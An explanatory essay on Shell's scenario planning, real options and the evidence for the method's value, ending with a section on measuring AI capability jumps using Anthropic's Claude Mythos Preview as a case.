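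Van der Heijden, who took over Shell's scenario team in 1988, compares scenarios to the conditions in a wind tunnel, where engineers test a model aircraft, change the design and test it again. One of his examples is a multinational company under pressure to leave South Africa in the early 1990s. Its possible strategies were to withdraw, continue as before, invest only for the short term or invest for the long term. The scenarios for the country ranged from "Ostrich", in which an unrepresentative government stayed in power, to "Flamingos", in which diverse groups shared in a slow improvement. Van der Heijden would assess every strategy in every scenario for financial performance, risk, and fit with the company's strengths and culture. In his experience, most management teams avoid combining these assessments into a single score. They keep adjusting the strategies until the choice becomes clear,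 often by making them more flexible.

### Scenarios for one decision

Shell's 1973 scenarios described the whole oil market, which is too broad for many decisions. Wack discussed how to turn scenarios into strategy in a second *Harvard Business Review* article, "Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids" (1985). Its diagram headed "Option Generation" has puzzled readers. Thomas Chermack's *Using Scenarios*, a practitioner's guide that reprints the diagram, calls it cryptic and its two-paragraph explanation "entirely unsatisfactory".

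Planners start with global scenarios and narrow them to specific ones about a project or an issue. They create options by combining these with a study of the company's competitive position and with its strategic vision. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Wack linked global scenarios with possibility, competitive positioning with relativity and strategic vision with creativity. By vision he meant an ability to ask the right questions and to be amazed, rather than a plan handed down by the chief executive. He also had a practical test for vision, which was whether it matched what the organisation could do to the conditions it might face. He compared an organisation to an animal that prospers in a particular habitat.

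In *Scenarios designed to improve decision making*, Duncan and Wack (1994) apply the narrower kind of scenario to a Latin American oil producer deciding whether to buy a small, somewhat inefficient refinery in the United States. They start by roughly sketching several possible futures for the wider economy, then bring in managers to develop scenarios about the decision itself. The buyer would presumably care less about world growth than about, say, American fuel standards or the price gap between crude oil and petrol, so even an excellent scenario might not help with the decision if it left these out.

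Even a focused scenario shows little about whether the company can cope with it. Van der Heijden describes a small refining company that competes in its local market with much larger international rivals. It is closer to its customers, which helps because crude oil costs less to ship than finished products. A nearby producer also supplies it with crude of steady quality. These advantages make it the cheapest supplier, but only while the refinery runs full. The company therefore spends its profits on filling stations and its reputation, which keep the refinery full. If it expanded into more distant markets, it would lose much of its advantage.

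Once managers have set out what makes the business work, they can see what a scenario would do to it. A scenario with 15 per cent less local demand would be much worse for this company than for a rival with refineries in ten countries, because the business depends on running one refinery at capacity. Its managers might look for ways to break even at lower output, or for another local market where they could run the same kind of business. Van der Heijden calls the first a capability option, since it repairs a weakness, and the second a portfolio option, since it uses an existing strength in a new place. He writes that many scenario workshops stop before this stage and leave managers asking "So what?"

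Wack also seems to have wanted scenarios to lead to options and a strategic vision. Futurescreening (2015) reports this finding from a study of his personal papers by Chermack and Laura Coons. In their reading, scenarios are a step towards decisions and should not be treated as the finished product.

Cornelius and colleagues trace Shell's first attempt at a focused scenario to one for the centrally planned economies in 1982, and say that the practice was the norm by 1988. By 2005 Shell was using global scenarios for the group's overall direction, focused scenarios for a country or business, and project scenarios for individual investments. Anyone proposing a project had to show that it could withstand both the global scenarios and the relevant focused one.

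### Paying to wait

Some of the best options let a company delay a decision. Cornelius and colleagues connect scenarios with real options, which give a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can pay a small sum now for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

Suppose a plant costs $100 million and will be worth $150 million if demand is high but only $60 million if it is low. The company can build now, or it can pay $5 million to reserve the site and build only if demand turns out to be high. At even odds, building now gains $5 million on average and waiting gains $20 million. In fact, waiting is the best choice whenever the chance of high demand is between 10 and 87.5 per cent. Managers can disagree widely about the odds and still agree on what to do. (The sums leave out the profits that the company would miss by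 opening later.)

The usual way to value a project is to forecast its cash flows and discount them for time and risk. Cornelius and colleagues point out that when the future is very uncertain, companies use a high discount rate. This allows for things going worse than forecast, but not for them going better. The method also tends to assume that managers will follow the original plan whatever happens. An oil company, however, explores a little, then explores more, then develops the field, and it can stop before each stage.

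Scenarios can show which options might become valuable and what conditions would justify using them. They can also help value those options, because the standard formulas for financial options rely on how much a price has moved in the past, which is a poor guide if the market is about to change.

Cornelius and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined company that finds natural gas in West Africa in the mid-1990s. To sell it in the United States, the company would have to liquefy the gas, ship it across the Atlantic and turn it back into gas. American gas averaged $2 per million British thermal units (a measure of energy) from 1991 to 1999, so the project would have lost money. From 2000 to early 2005, the average was $4.60. The paper suggests that scenarios covering cleaner power stations, tighter environmental rules and limits on American drilling could have helped the company anticipate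 the price rise and invest in the whole chain from the gas field to the American customer.

Later events make the example less convincing. The paper predicted that the United States would need much more imported gas, but the shale boom soon gave the country plenty of its own. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the boom also did not fit the world energy model that Shell built for its 2007 scenarios. A company that had committed to the whole chain in 2005 could have lost heavily, while one that had paid to keep the option open would have lost much less. This is a good argument for real options, although not quite the one the paper made.

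Waiting can also let a rival move first. Cornelius and colleagues note that an oil company's decision to explore a field sends a signal to competitors and may change what they do. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes how Han Smit and Thras Moraitis account for rivals' reactions by combining scenarios with real options and game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Smit and Moraitis apply this approach to a staged airport expansion and a mining company's acquisitions. Moving early can discourage rivals, but waiting leaves a company free to change course, and the right balance depends partly on how many others want the same thing.

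### Planning as learning

If a company keeps adjusting its strategy as events unfold, plans go out of date quickly, and its managers' ability to notice and respond matters more. Arie de Geus, who ran planning at Shell, made this argument in a 1988 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Planning as Learning". Arthur D. Little's *The Challenges of Profound Change* quotes its best-known claim, that the only competitive advantage of the future company will be its managers' ability to learn faster than their competitors. "Only" seems too strong for an oil company, since a cheap oilfield is also a considerable advantage. But the article gave planners a clear purpose, to help managers revise their picture of the world before a crisis forced them to. Some of de Geus's colleagues were unconvinced. According to *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a page on his website, there was a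 lot of scepticism at the time about whether senior decision-making in a company like Shell counted as learning.

To help managers revise their picture of the world, planners first had to find out what it was. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, also on de Geus's site, describes how consultants at Shell prepared for a review. They interviewed every member of the management team, along with people at other levels of the company, some outsiders, and sometimes customers and suppliers. The interviews were private and anonymous. Two interviewers took notes while one of them asked the questions, and nobody made a recording. A manager who doubts the official strategy is more likely to admit it in such an interview than in a meeting with his boss. After the interviews, the consultants tried to combine the separate mental models into an understanding the team could share.

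Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell's top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, which dealt with global growth and shifts in power. Some people blamed the planners for failing to listen to executives, and others thought the scenarios had too little to do with energy or Shell. When van der Heijden took over the scenario team, he introduced structured interviews with the company's leaders about their main concerns, hopes and uncertainties. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months interviewing more than 100 executives for three or four hours each before writing a scenario.

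Wilkinson and Kupers call the approach effective because executives afterwards rarely dismissed a scenario as irrelevant or too dangerous to share, though they sometimes asked for rewrites. This is weak evidence that the scenarios improved decisions. Executives may also accept a scenario because it matches what they already think, and a planner who has spent six months hearing about their worries could easily write one that does. The interviews help most when planners use them to find assumptions worth challenging, as well as topics executives want to discuss.

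### Where the link breaks

Even good scenarios can fail to influence strategy. One reason is that they have no connection to the moments when a company commits its money. Wack thought scenarios should have their own timing rather than be part of the annual plan, because he had little faith in annual plans. In presentations to Shell's managing directors in 1981 and 1982, he compared strategic planning to a rain dance, using a phrase from the organisational theorist Russell Ackoff. The dance takes place at a set time each year and has no effect on the weather, but people use it to explain everything that happens afterwards.

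Cornelius and colleagues support Wack on this. When Shell made all its business units respond to the global scenarios at the same time, the quality of the responses varied, because units worked seriously on strategy only occasionally. Requiring each project to be tested against scenarios avoids much of this problem, because the test comes when someone wants to spend a lot of money and managers have the most reason to think about what might go wrong.

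Scenarios also fail when the people who have to act on them had no part in making them. Schoemaker and Phadnis say in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025) that this happened with Shell's first scenarios around 1970, which a small group of planners in London developed without involving enough senior leaders. They think later scenarios had more influence because senior leaders took more ownership of them, even if the scenarios were perhaps less brilliant. Wack put more weight on whether the scenarios changed how managers saw the world. The two explanations overlap, since people find it easier to believe a conclusion they helped to reach.

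NASA's Johnson Space Center had a similar experience. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Steven González, who spent more than three decades at NASA, and Loizos Heracleous. In 2005 the center's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of growing commercial and foreign space programmes. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a 2006 retreat they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on traditional assumptions. But one of the rejected ideas, that the center could bring together the work of commercial and international partners, gradually gained support and led to new alliances. The scenarios eventually affected strategy, but an organisation with less time might not have been able to wait.

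The episode also shows a problem with asking leaders to write the scenarios, because NASA's leaders produced a future they already believed in. Art Kleiner describes another such failure in strategy+business. At the height of the dot-com bubble, he helped an internet service provider develop four scenarios. Three promised easy success. In the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet start-ups. Kleiner could not get the group to take Gruel seriously, although preparing for it would mainly have meant saving cash and spending less. The company did not survive. Its staff had taken part in the whole exercise, so participation alone was not enough.

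Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that scenarios need support from flexible strategies, continuous monitoring, an organisation that can change course, good decision-making and strong leadership. At Shell, they write, senior support was not enough, and the company also had to train people, coordinate their work and redesign its planning system. An earlier paper, *Integrating scenarios into strategic planning at Royal Dutch/Shell* (Schoemaker and van der Heijden, 1992), says that Shell also fed what its business units learned back into planning for the whole group.

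Their examples are plausible but come largely from the authors' own experience, and Schoemaker founded a company that specialises in scenario planning. Planners at an American water utility, for instance, handed their scenarios to operational managers who did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted to take part. A chemical company they call Alchemy did better. Around 2011 it involved the supply-chain leaders of 18 business units in a project covering 13 countries, and tested its strategy for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios. By mid-2014 the initiatives that suited most of the scenarios were going smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. This is roughly the result one would hope for, although the initiatives that suited most scenarios might also have been easier to carry out.

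Managers decide when to change course by watching for signposts, observable events that they have agreed in advance would show a particular scenario unfolding. Without signposts, managers at the company that paid $5 million to reserve a site might argue for years about whether demand had really risen. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces with goods other than weapons, ran a more elaborate system. Every quarter, 15 experts assessed about 20 signals in each of several categories, then debated the most relevant 20 to 30 with managers. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, the agency used the system to spot a slowdown in the commercial use of radio tags for tracking goods, which let it adjust its logistics plans sooner.

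They add that the most useful signals are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, because these suggest that the scenarios need revising. Shell failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, even though, according to Cornelius and colleagues, its planners had been speculating since 1982 about how long the Soviet Union would last.

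## Whether the practice worked

Shell (2013) wrote in its anniversary history that in 1973 "the global economy was shocked by a major oil crisis. Shell wasn't." This is useful to another company only if the planners saw the crisis coming, managers acted on the warning, and Shell did better than it would have done without the warning. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims and weakest for the last.

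### How close the scenarios came

Wack published his account in 1985, more than a decade after the events. Jefferson, who joined Shell just after the crisis began, kept the scenario books, and the prices in them are useful for checking everyone's recollections.

| Shell document | Highest price it included | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 paper, for 1975 | $2.75 | $11 to $13, depending on the measure |
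| January 1971 paper, for 1985 | $3.50 | about $27 |
| January 1973 scenario book, "Energy Crisis" | $6.15 | about $11 by early 1974 |

Inflation explains only part of the miss for 1985, since $27 in that year was worth about $10 in 1971 money. The 1971 paper was mainly a forecast, so it counts more against Shell's old methods than against scenarios. The January 1973 book is harder to excuse because the planners wrote it after Wack had presented the coming shortage to top management. Even so, their worst case put oil at only about two and a half times its price at the time, and the actual price more than quadrupled. They also expected the break around 1975, but a war brought it forward.

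Later accounts are more flattering. Art Kleiner writes in strategy+business that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners were telling Shell that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. Wack may have gone further in conversation than his team did on paper, but only the written record survives. Jefferson recalls that Sir David Barran, who chaired Shell's British parent company until 1972, asked him what oil would cost once the Tehran agreement expired, and that he gave a best guess of $10 to $12. His guess was excellent, but he didn't publish it until about fifty years later.

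Sources disagree even about who named the crisis "the rapids" and when. Kleiner says Wack gave the future this name in 1975, but the term was already in the scenario book of October 1974, and Jefferson credits it to a colleague, Gareth Price. Wack may have used a later name for an earlier idea when he included the rapids in his account of 1973, but this makes the sequence neater than the documents support.

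Shell's planners correctly anticipated the direction of oil prices and why exporters would prefer higher prices to higher output. Whether that was good enough depends on the decision the scenarios were meant to inform.

### What Shell did with the warning

The error in the price hardly mattered to a manager deciding whether to build a refinery. Oil at $6.15 would have slowed the growth in demand, and oil at $11 slowed it more, so either figure was a reason to hold back. Jefferson remembers the scenario team influencing refining and chemicals in much this way, by curbing unfounded optimism about heavy investment. In 1975 Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because orders had picked up, but Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only restocking. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk the European refining business out of expanding.

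These are probably the best examples of scenarios proving useful at Shell, but they are hard to verify. A refinery that was never built has no accounts to examine, and the man who reports these examples also gave the advice.

The clearest investment traced to the early scenarios went badly. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business. Jimmy Davidson, the former head of planning, later said that Ted Newland's work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the high-temperature gas-cooled reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share.

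Shell's planners were right about the oil market, the subject on which they were trying to change managers' minds, but this did not help them judge the prospects for nuclear power. Oil became far more expensive than they had dared to write, which should have helped nuclear power compete. But a reactor's success also depends on what it costs to build and how long it takes, and some people at Shell were already worried about construction times in 1971. The planners stayed hopeful in their scenario books for years. In January 1976 they still expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990, and they did not conclude until June 1978 that long lead times ruled out a significant advance.

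The timing casts doubt on other supposed results of the scenarios. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) credits the scenarios with preparing Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, and mentions a large gas plant that the company opened in Brunei in 1972. Such plants took years to build, so Shell must have committed to this one well before Wack's presentation in September 1972.

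The record after 1973 is more mixed. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland adopted an optimistic scenario, the "New Belle Epoque", that most of their colleagues doubted, and that the two were slow to see the risk of another upheaval in the Middle East. He says he had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, and that only one member of the team agreed with him. He also faults the two men for preparing too late for the mid-1980s oil price collapse. Kleiner, by contrast, counts both the 1979 shock and the 1986 collapse among Shell's successes, and describes Newland reciting "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors in 1982 to show what would happen to OPEC.

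Jefferson was a rival of Wack's and gives himself a good share of the credit, so his version needs as much caution as Wack's. A simpler reason both men can find successes is that Shell wrote so many scenarios that some were bound to be right, and people retell those. By 2013 it had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates, usually with at least two scenarios in each. In 1977, for example, one scenario had inflation rising sharply and conflict in the Middle East shaking the world economy, which looks impressive after 1979. Another, called "Carter Miracle", had President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restoring confidence.

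### From seventh to second

Many retellings end with a ranking. According to Mind Tools, a management-training site, Shell became the second most profitable oil company after the 1973 crisis, up from seventh the year before. The site gives no source. Faster Than Normal's *Scenario Planning* describes Shell as the world's seventh-largest oil company in 1971, which is a claim about size rather than profit.

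The claim about size is wrong because Shell was already the second-largest oil company by sales in 1971, behind Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon). The claim about profit might be true for some year and measure, but the retellings specify neither.

An older, vaguer version of the claim is easier to defend. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, wrote in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that Shell went from one of the weaker of the "Seven Sisters", the seven companies that dominated the oil business, to one of the two largest. Kleiner writes that *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" in the late 1960s because its finances were relatively weak, and that it later became one of the industry's two breakout leaders, along with Exxon. As people repeated the story, "one of the weaker of seven" may have become "seventh", and a change over many years may have become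 a change over one year. This is a guess, but it fits the versions in circulation.

Even if Shell's finances did improve this much, scenarios are only one possible reason. Shell was not a partner in Aramco, the American-owned company that produced Saudi Arabia's oil, so it had less to lose than Exxon, Texaco, Mobil and what is now Chevron when the Saudi government took Aramco over. Shell's loose structure may have helped too. To isolate the effect of the scenarios, one would want to compare several similar oil companies, some with scenario teams and some without, but Shell is a single case.

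In their history of Shell's scenario practice, Wilkinson and Kupers report "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and they call the story about the oil crises a mythology. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the practice. Both had good reason to find a success, since Wilkinson had spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team and Kupers had been a senior executive there.

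They still think scenarios were worth having. They say scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, while the global ones helped "only indirectly", by exposing assumptions, making leaders more comfortable with uncertainty and helping the company adapt quickly in a crisis. In 2008, for instance, the planners presented scenarios of recession and recovery to Shell's executive committee within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse, because they had already used their energy model to trace the effects of a deep recession. That speed is a real benefit, but it is much less than predicting the crisis, which the same model had not done.

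### Gas from Sakhalin

Vecchiato has made the most careful attempt to trace how scenarios influenced an investment. His study covers Shell's project off Sakhalin, a Russian island north of Japan, from 1994 to 2016, and draws on company documents, press reports and 26 interviews with managers and outside experts.

By the early 2000s Shell was producing oil there and had to decide whether to develop a large gas field too. Developing it meant building a pipeline down the length of the island and a plant to liquefy the gas for shipping. Shell had two global scenarios at the time. In "Business Class", gas gradually overtook oil, and the companies that owned pipelines and liquefaction plants did best. In "Prism", oil stayed dominant for another two decades. The planners also wrote scenarios for Russia. In one, Vladimir Putin's new government was as friendly to foreign investors as Boris Yeltsin's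 had been, and in another it was much more nationalist.

Shell went ahead with the project in May 2003, expecting to spend about $10 billion, but only after getting the Russian government to promise in a letter that it would honour its contract. The scenarios did not include most of what happened next. The planners did not anticipate that state-controlled Gazprom would get a monopoly on gas exports, that the government would arrest the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, or that the project's cost would double. They also did not foresee that Russia would suspend the project's environmental licences in September 2006.

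Less than three months after the suspension, Shell and its Japanese partners sold Gazprom just over half of the project for $7.45 billion, which cut Shell's share from 55 per cent to 27.5 per cent. Many analysts called this a capitulation and thought ExxonMobil, which ran the neighbouring project, was defending its position better. But ExxonMobil could not get permission to export its gas, and was still bargaining with Gazprom over the price in late 2017. Shell's project began exporting gas in 2009 and made a $4 billion profit in 2011.

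Vecchiato argues that the scenarios had led Shell's managers to believe that the pipeline and the plant would be the source of their advantage, and that an ambitious Russian government was the main obstacle. So when the government moved against them in a way nobody had predicted, they quickly saw that finishing the plant with a smaller share was better than fighting over a larger one.

This is plausible, and better documented than anything about 1973. But the scenarios covered both answers to whether gas would overtake oil and whether Putin would be friendly, so the planners were almost certain to include the right ones. Events then firmly convinced the managers of one answer to each question, and ExxonMobil's managers could see the same events. ExxonMobil's managers may have chosen differently because they had a different contract or were more willing to risk confrontation. Vecchiato acknowledges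 that a single case cannot settle the matter. He also points out that scenarios can do harm in the same way, because managers who become convinced of the wrong source of advantage will look less hard for the right one.

The verdict also depends on where the story stops. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Shell announced that it would leave the project.

### When the insight threatens the business

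In the 1980s Shell's planners recognized climate change, a deeper threat to the company than OPEC had been. Shell staff first completed an 87-page internal study, "The Greenhouse Effect", in November 1985. According to DeSmog's *Lost Decade* (2023), which draws on documents that the Dutch climate activist Vatan Hüzeir collected, a confidential 1986 version warned of climate impacts "larger than any that have occurred over the last 12,000 years".

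In October 1989 the planners explored the problem in two global scenarios. In "Sustainable World", governments took the environment seriously, clean fuels spread, and the energy industry had to rebuild itself around them. In "Global Mercantilism", countries put their economic interests first, and average temperatures rose by well over 1.5°C. The planners described refugees crossing borders in unstoppable numbers and added that "civilisation could prove a fragile thing". The next month, Shell's British company wrote that concern about global warming would reduce fossil fuel production as governments promoted renewables.

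This was impressive scenario work. The planners connected a slow physical process to politics and migration, and told managers plainly what it might mean for their industry, as Wack had wanted. Yet oil and gas remained the core of the business. DeSmog, which investigates climate disinformation, reports that Shell later took part in lobby groups that opposed action on climate change, including the Global Climate Coalition. In 2023 its chief executive, Wael Sawan, said he believed in the role of oil and gas "for a long, long time to come".

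Interpretations of this evidence differ. Shell told DeSmog that it had no unique knowledge of climate change and had documented its position publicly for more than thirty years. Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell*, finds that the scenario archives do not support the conclusion that Shell actively tried to dismiss early climate warnings. Her finding is compatible with DeSmog's evidence, most of which comes from outside the scenarios. The planners could have been candid in their books while other parts of the company lobbied. The scenarios also had some effect. Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell's chairman, Lo van Wachem, asked for work on sustainability in the mid-1980s, that it took years to shape opinion inside the group, and that Shell's 1998 sustainability report was one of the first by a major energy company to acknowledge the challenge.

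The two warnings differed in who would be harmed if Shell ignored them. If Shell had ignored the shortage of the 1970s, it would have owned refineries and tankers it did not need, so Shell itself would have borne most of the loss. If it ignored climate change, most of the damage would fall on other people, many of them not yet born, while Shell would bear the cost of acting early at once. Its competitors could also sell the oil it left in the ground. Changing how managers see the world does little about this, because a manager can fully understand the problem and still find it more profitable to carry on.

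Shell's first response to one surprise made the other worse. After 1973 it built up a coal business that eventually reached the United States, Canada, Australia and South Africa.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem is common. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies published. Most companies gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or used them in strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. The researchers called much of the scenario work box-ticking. The companies may have done more in private than they reported, but they were writing for investors and had good reason to mention any decision that made them look prepared.

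### Experiments on judgement

Case studies cannot show what the same managers would have decided without scenarios. Experiments can test this, at least for small decisions, but few have been run. In a 2016 MIT Sloan Management Review article, Shardul Phadnis and two colleagues at MIT described the evidence on how scenarios affect executives' judgement as "almost nonexistent" and said the few existing experiments conflicted.

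Paul Schoemaker, a former member of Shell's planning staff, ran one of the earliest experiments on scenario planning in 1993, testing how it affected students' confidence ranges. A confidence range is a low and a high figure, given with a probability, such as 90 per cent, that the true figure lies between them. Most people make their ranges much too narrow, so the truth falls outside a 90 per cent range far more than one time in ten. Students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges. Since the usual mistake is overconfidence, this is probably an improvement, but a wider range is not in itself more accurate, and one as wide as $1 to $1,000 for the price of oil would be useless.

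In another experiment with students, from 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments with people who made long-range investment decisions for a living. The experiments concerned transport infrastructure, which takes years to build and lasts for decades, and the companies and public agencies involved intended to use the results in their real planning. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) explains that each participant first judged a list of possible investments two to six days before the workshop, without having seen any of the four scenarios. The researchers could then compare these judgments with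 those the participants made after using a scenario.

Phadnis and colleagues found that the experts judged an investment more favourably after working with a scenario in which it proved useful, and less favourably after one in which it did badly. Their overall confidence neither rose nor fell. For example, a port official who is lukewarm about a new rail terminal will probably like it more after spending a day on a scenario in which fuel is expensive and freight moves from road to rail.

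This is good evidence that scenarios change judgements, as Wack wanted them to. It is also slightly worrying, because the expert in the example has learned nothing about whether fuel will be expensive. If one scenario can move him towards favouring the terminal, another could have moved him away from it, so whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision. Using several scenarios offers some protection. Chermack and colleagues, one of whom is Phadnis, cite these experiments as evidence that scenarios lead people towards more flexible strategies. But nobody knows yet whether the changed judgements were better, because it will take decades to find out which investments paid off.

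The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can mislead more directly, by inflating experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which experts on Canada and Japan considered detailed scenarios for those countries and estimated how likely various outcomes were. The more separate stories the experts broke the possibilities into, the more total probability they assigned, until their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent.

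Imagining scenarios in detail can lead an expert to give probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose he gives a country an 80 per cent chance of staying together and a 20 per cent chance of breaking up. He then imagines it breaking up after a referendum, after a court ruling and after a financial crisis. Each story seems believable on its own, so he gives each one 15 per cent, or 45 per cent in all. If he keeps his original 80 per cent for staying together, his total is 125 per cent. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less probable, because one more thing has to happen. Tetlock found that the open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible to this error because they were more willing to take each story seriously.

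Shell's planners generally avoided attaching probabilities to scenarios. This prevents calculation errors, but a manager can still come away overestimating how likely the most vivid scenario is. That could be a useful correction for someone who had been ignoring a danger, but it could distort the judgment of someone already worried about it even further.

Reviewers of the wider literature are mostly dissatisfied with it. The European Environment Agency analysed 52 evaluations of scenario planning and reported a shortage of research on its influence. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, write that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence about which features produce the benefit. Jefferson has rejected the "black box" label, pointing to how openly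 Shell shared its scenarios with governments and universities. That answers a charge of secrecy, but not Frith and Tapinos's call for evidence of cause and effect.

Chermack and colleagues are more positive and refer to the "proven advantages" of scenario planning, citing Schoemaker's 1993 paper and a 2023 review of reviews in the journal *Futures* by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette. "Proven" seems too strong. A review of reviews can be no better than the underlying studies, and in 2004 Schoemaker himself described the evidence for scenarios as anecdotal. Chermack and colleagues also say that the field still lacks standard criteria for telling a good scenario from a bad one. They do cite one encouraging 2025 study of environmental planning, in which people who built scenarios together came to trust each other more and paid more attention to how parts of a system affect one another.

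### Foresight and profit

There is reasonable evidence that scenarios widen people's ranges and change their judgements, but much less evidence that they give a company better foresight or make it more money.

Foresight is difficult to test partly because planners do not say which scenario will happen, but one can still check whether the set included what happened. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) does this with a computer program that generates scenarios. The program started from the relations among six countries as of January 2021 and could use up to five events in each scenario. It produced scenarios with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and all three were in the set. Someone who picked five pairs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of covering all three.

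This result is less impressive than it sounds, because hostile neighbours are much more likely to fight than a random pair of countries. The researchers also built the program after the wars had begun, so knowing the outcome almost certainly influenced their choice of countries and events. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program's scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The approach would be much more convincing if the researchers published a set of scenarios now and checked it in 2031. Human planners could do the same, but few seem to.

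The evidence on profit consists mostly of surveys and correlations. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which found that formal foresight work helped companies notice change, interpret it, influence others and learn. But the survey relied on what companies reported about themselves, and people who run a foresight department are likely to say it helps. In a 2018 study, Rohrbeck and Menes Kum assessed how well companies' foresight practices matched their needs in 2008 and found that the better-prepared companies were more profitable in 2015. This is the most favourable result of its kind, but it covers all sorts of foresight, not just scenarios. The companies also chose their own practices. A well-run company with money to spare is more likely to set up a planning team, and it would probably have done well anyway.

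## How capability jumps arrive and how AI developers plan for them now

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 240 pages long, describes a larger jump in capabilities than in most of the company's earlier releases. Because the episode is unusually well documented, it is a useful example of how large a jump can be and how much a developer's existing policies help.

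### Measuring a jump

The size of a jump is the distance between a model's score and the trend line, divided by the speed at which the line rises:

jump in months = 12 × (model's score − trend-line score on that date) ÷ yearly rise of the trend line

This needs a scale that works for both weak and strong models. No single test provides one, because strong models get nearly every question right and weak models get nearly every question wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method also common in school testing, to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Researchers can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests. Anthropic keeps its own version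 of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

Anthropic's best models improved along a fairly straight line, by about 13.6 points a year, up to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line. At 13.6 points a year, that gap equals 0.43 years of progress, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend.

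That figure is rough because most of Anthropic's tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its score precisely, and a different reasonable choice of tests would have changed the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, but its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The trend line rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, so a model with the April score would have been about six and a half months ahead of the trend in February. The early version was probably weaker. Still, a developer encounters a jump before anyone else does, when it may be larger than the published figure.

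One model is also not enough to tell whether the trend line has moved up once or become steeper; that takes results from later models. Anthropic tried to measure the change by fitting one line to its older models and another to its recent ones. The new line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the old one, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the turning point. The range is wide partly because the latest turning point leaves only two models, released two months apart, to define the new line.

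The next few models made the jump look more like a one-time gain. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was about one point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.7 was a different and weaker model, so its release did not mean that the company had lost the abilities it had gained. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documents, infers that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a bigger model. If so, the company would need another increase in size to repeat the gain. In June, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, as on the expected trend line in AI research.

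### The jump in cybersecurity

The general index could hide a larger jump in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its five-month lead on the general index is well inside that range, so the model may not have jumped much further in cybersecurity than it did overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same cybersecurity measure, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

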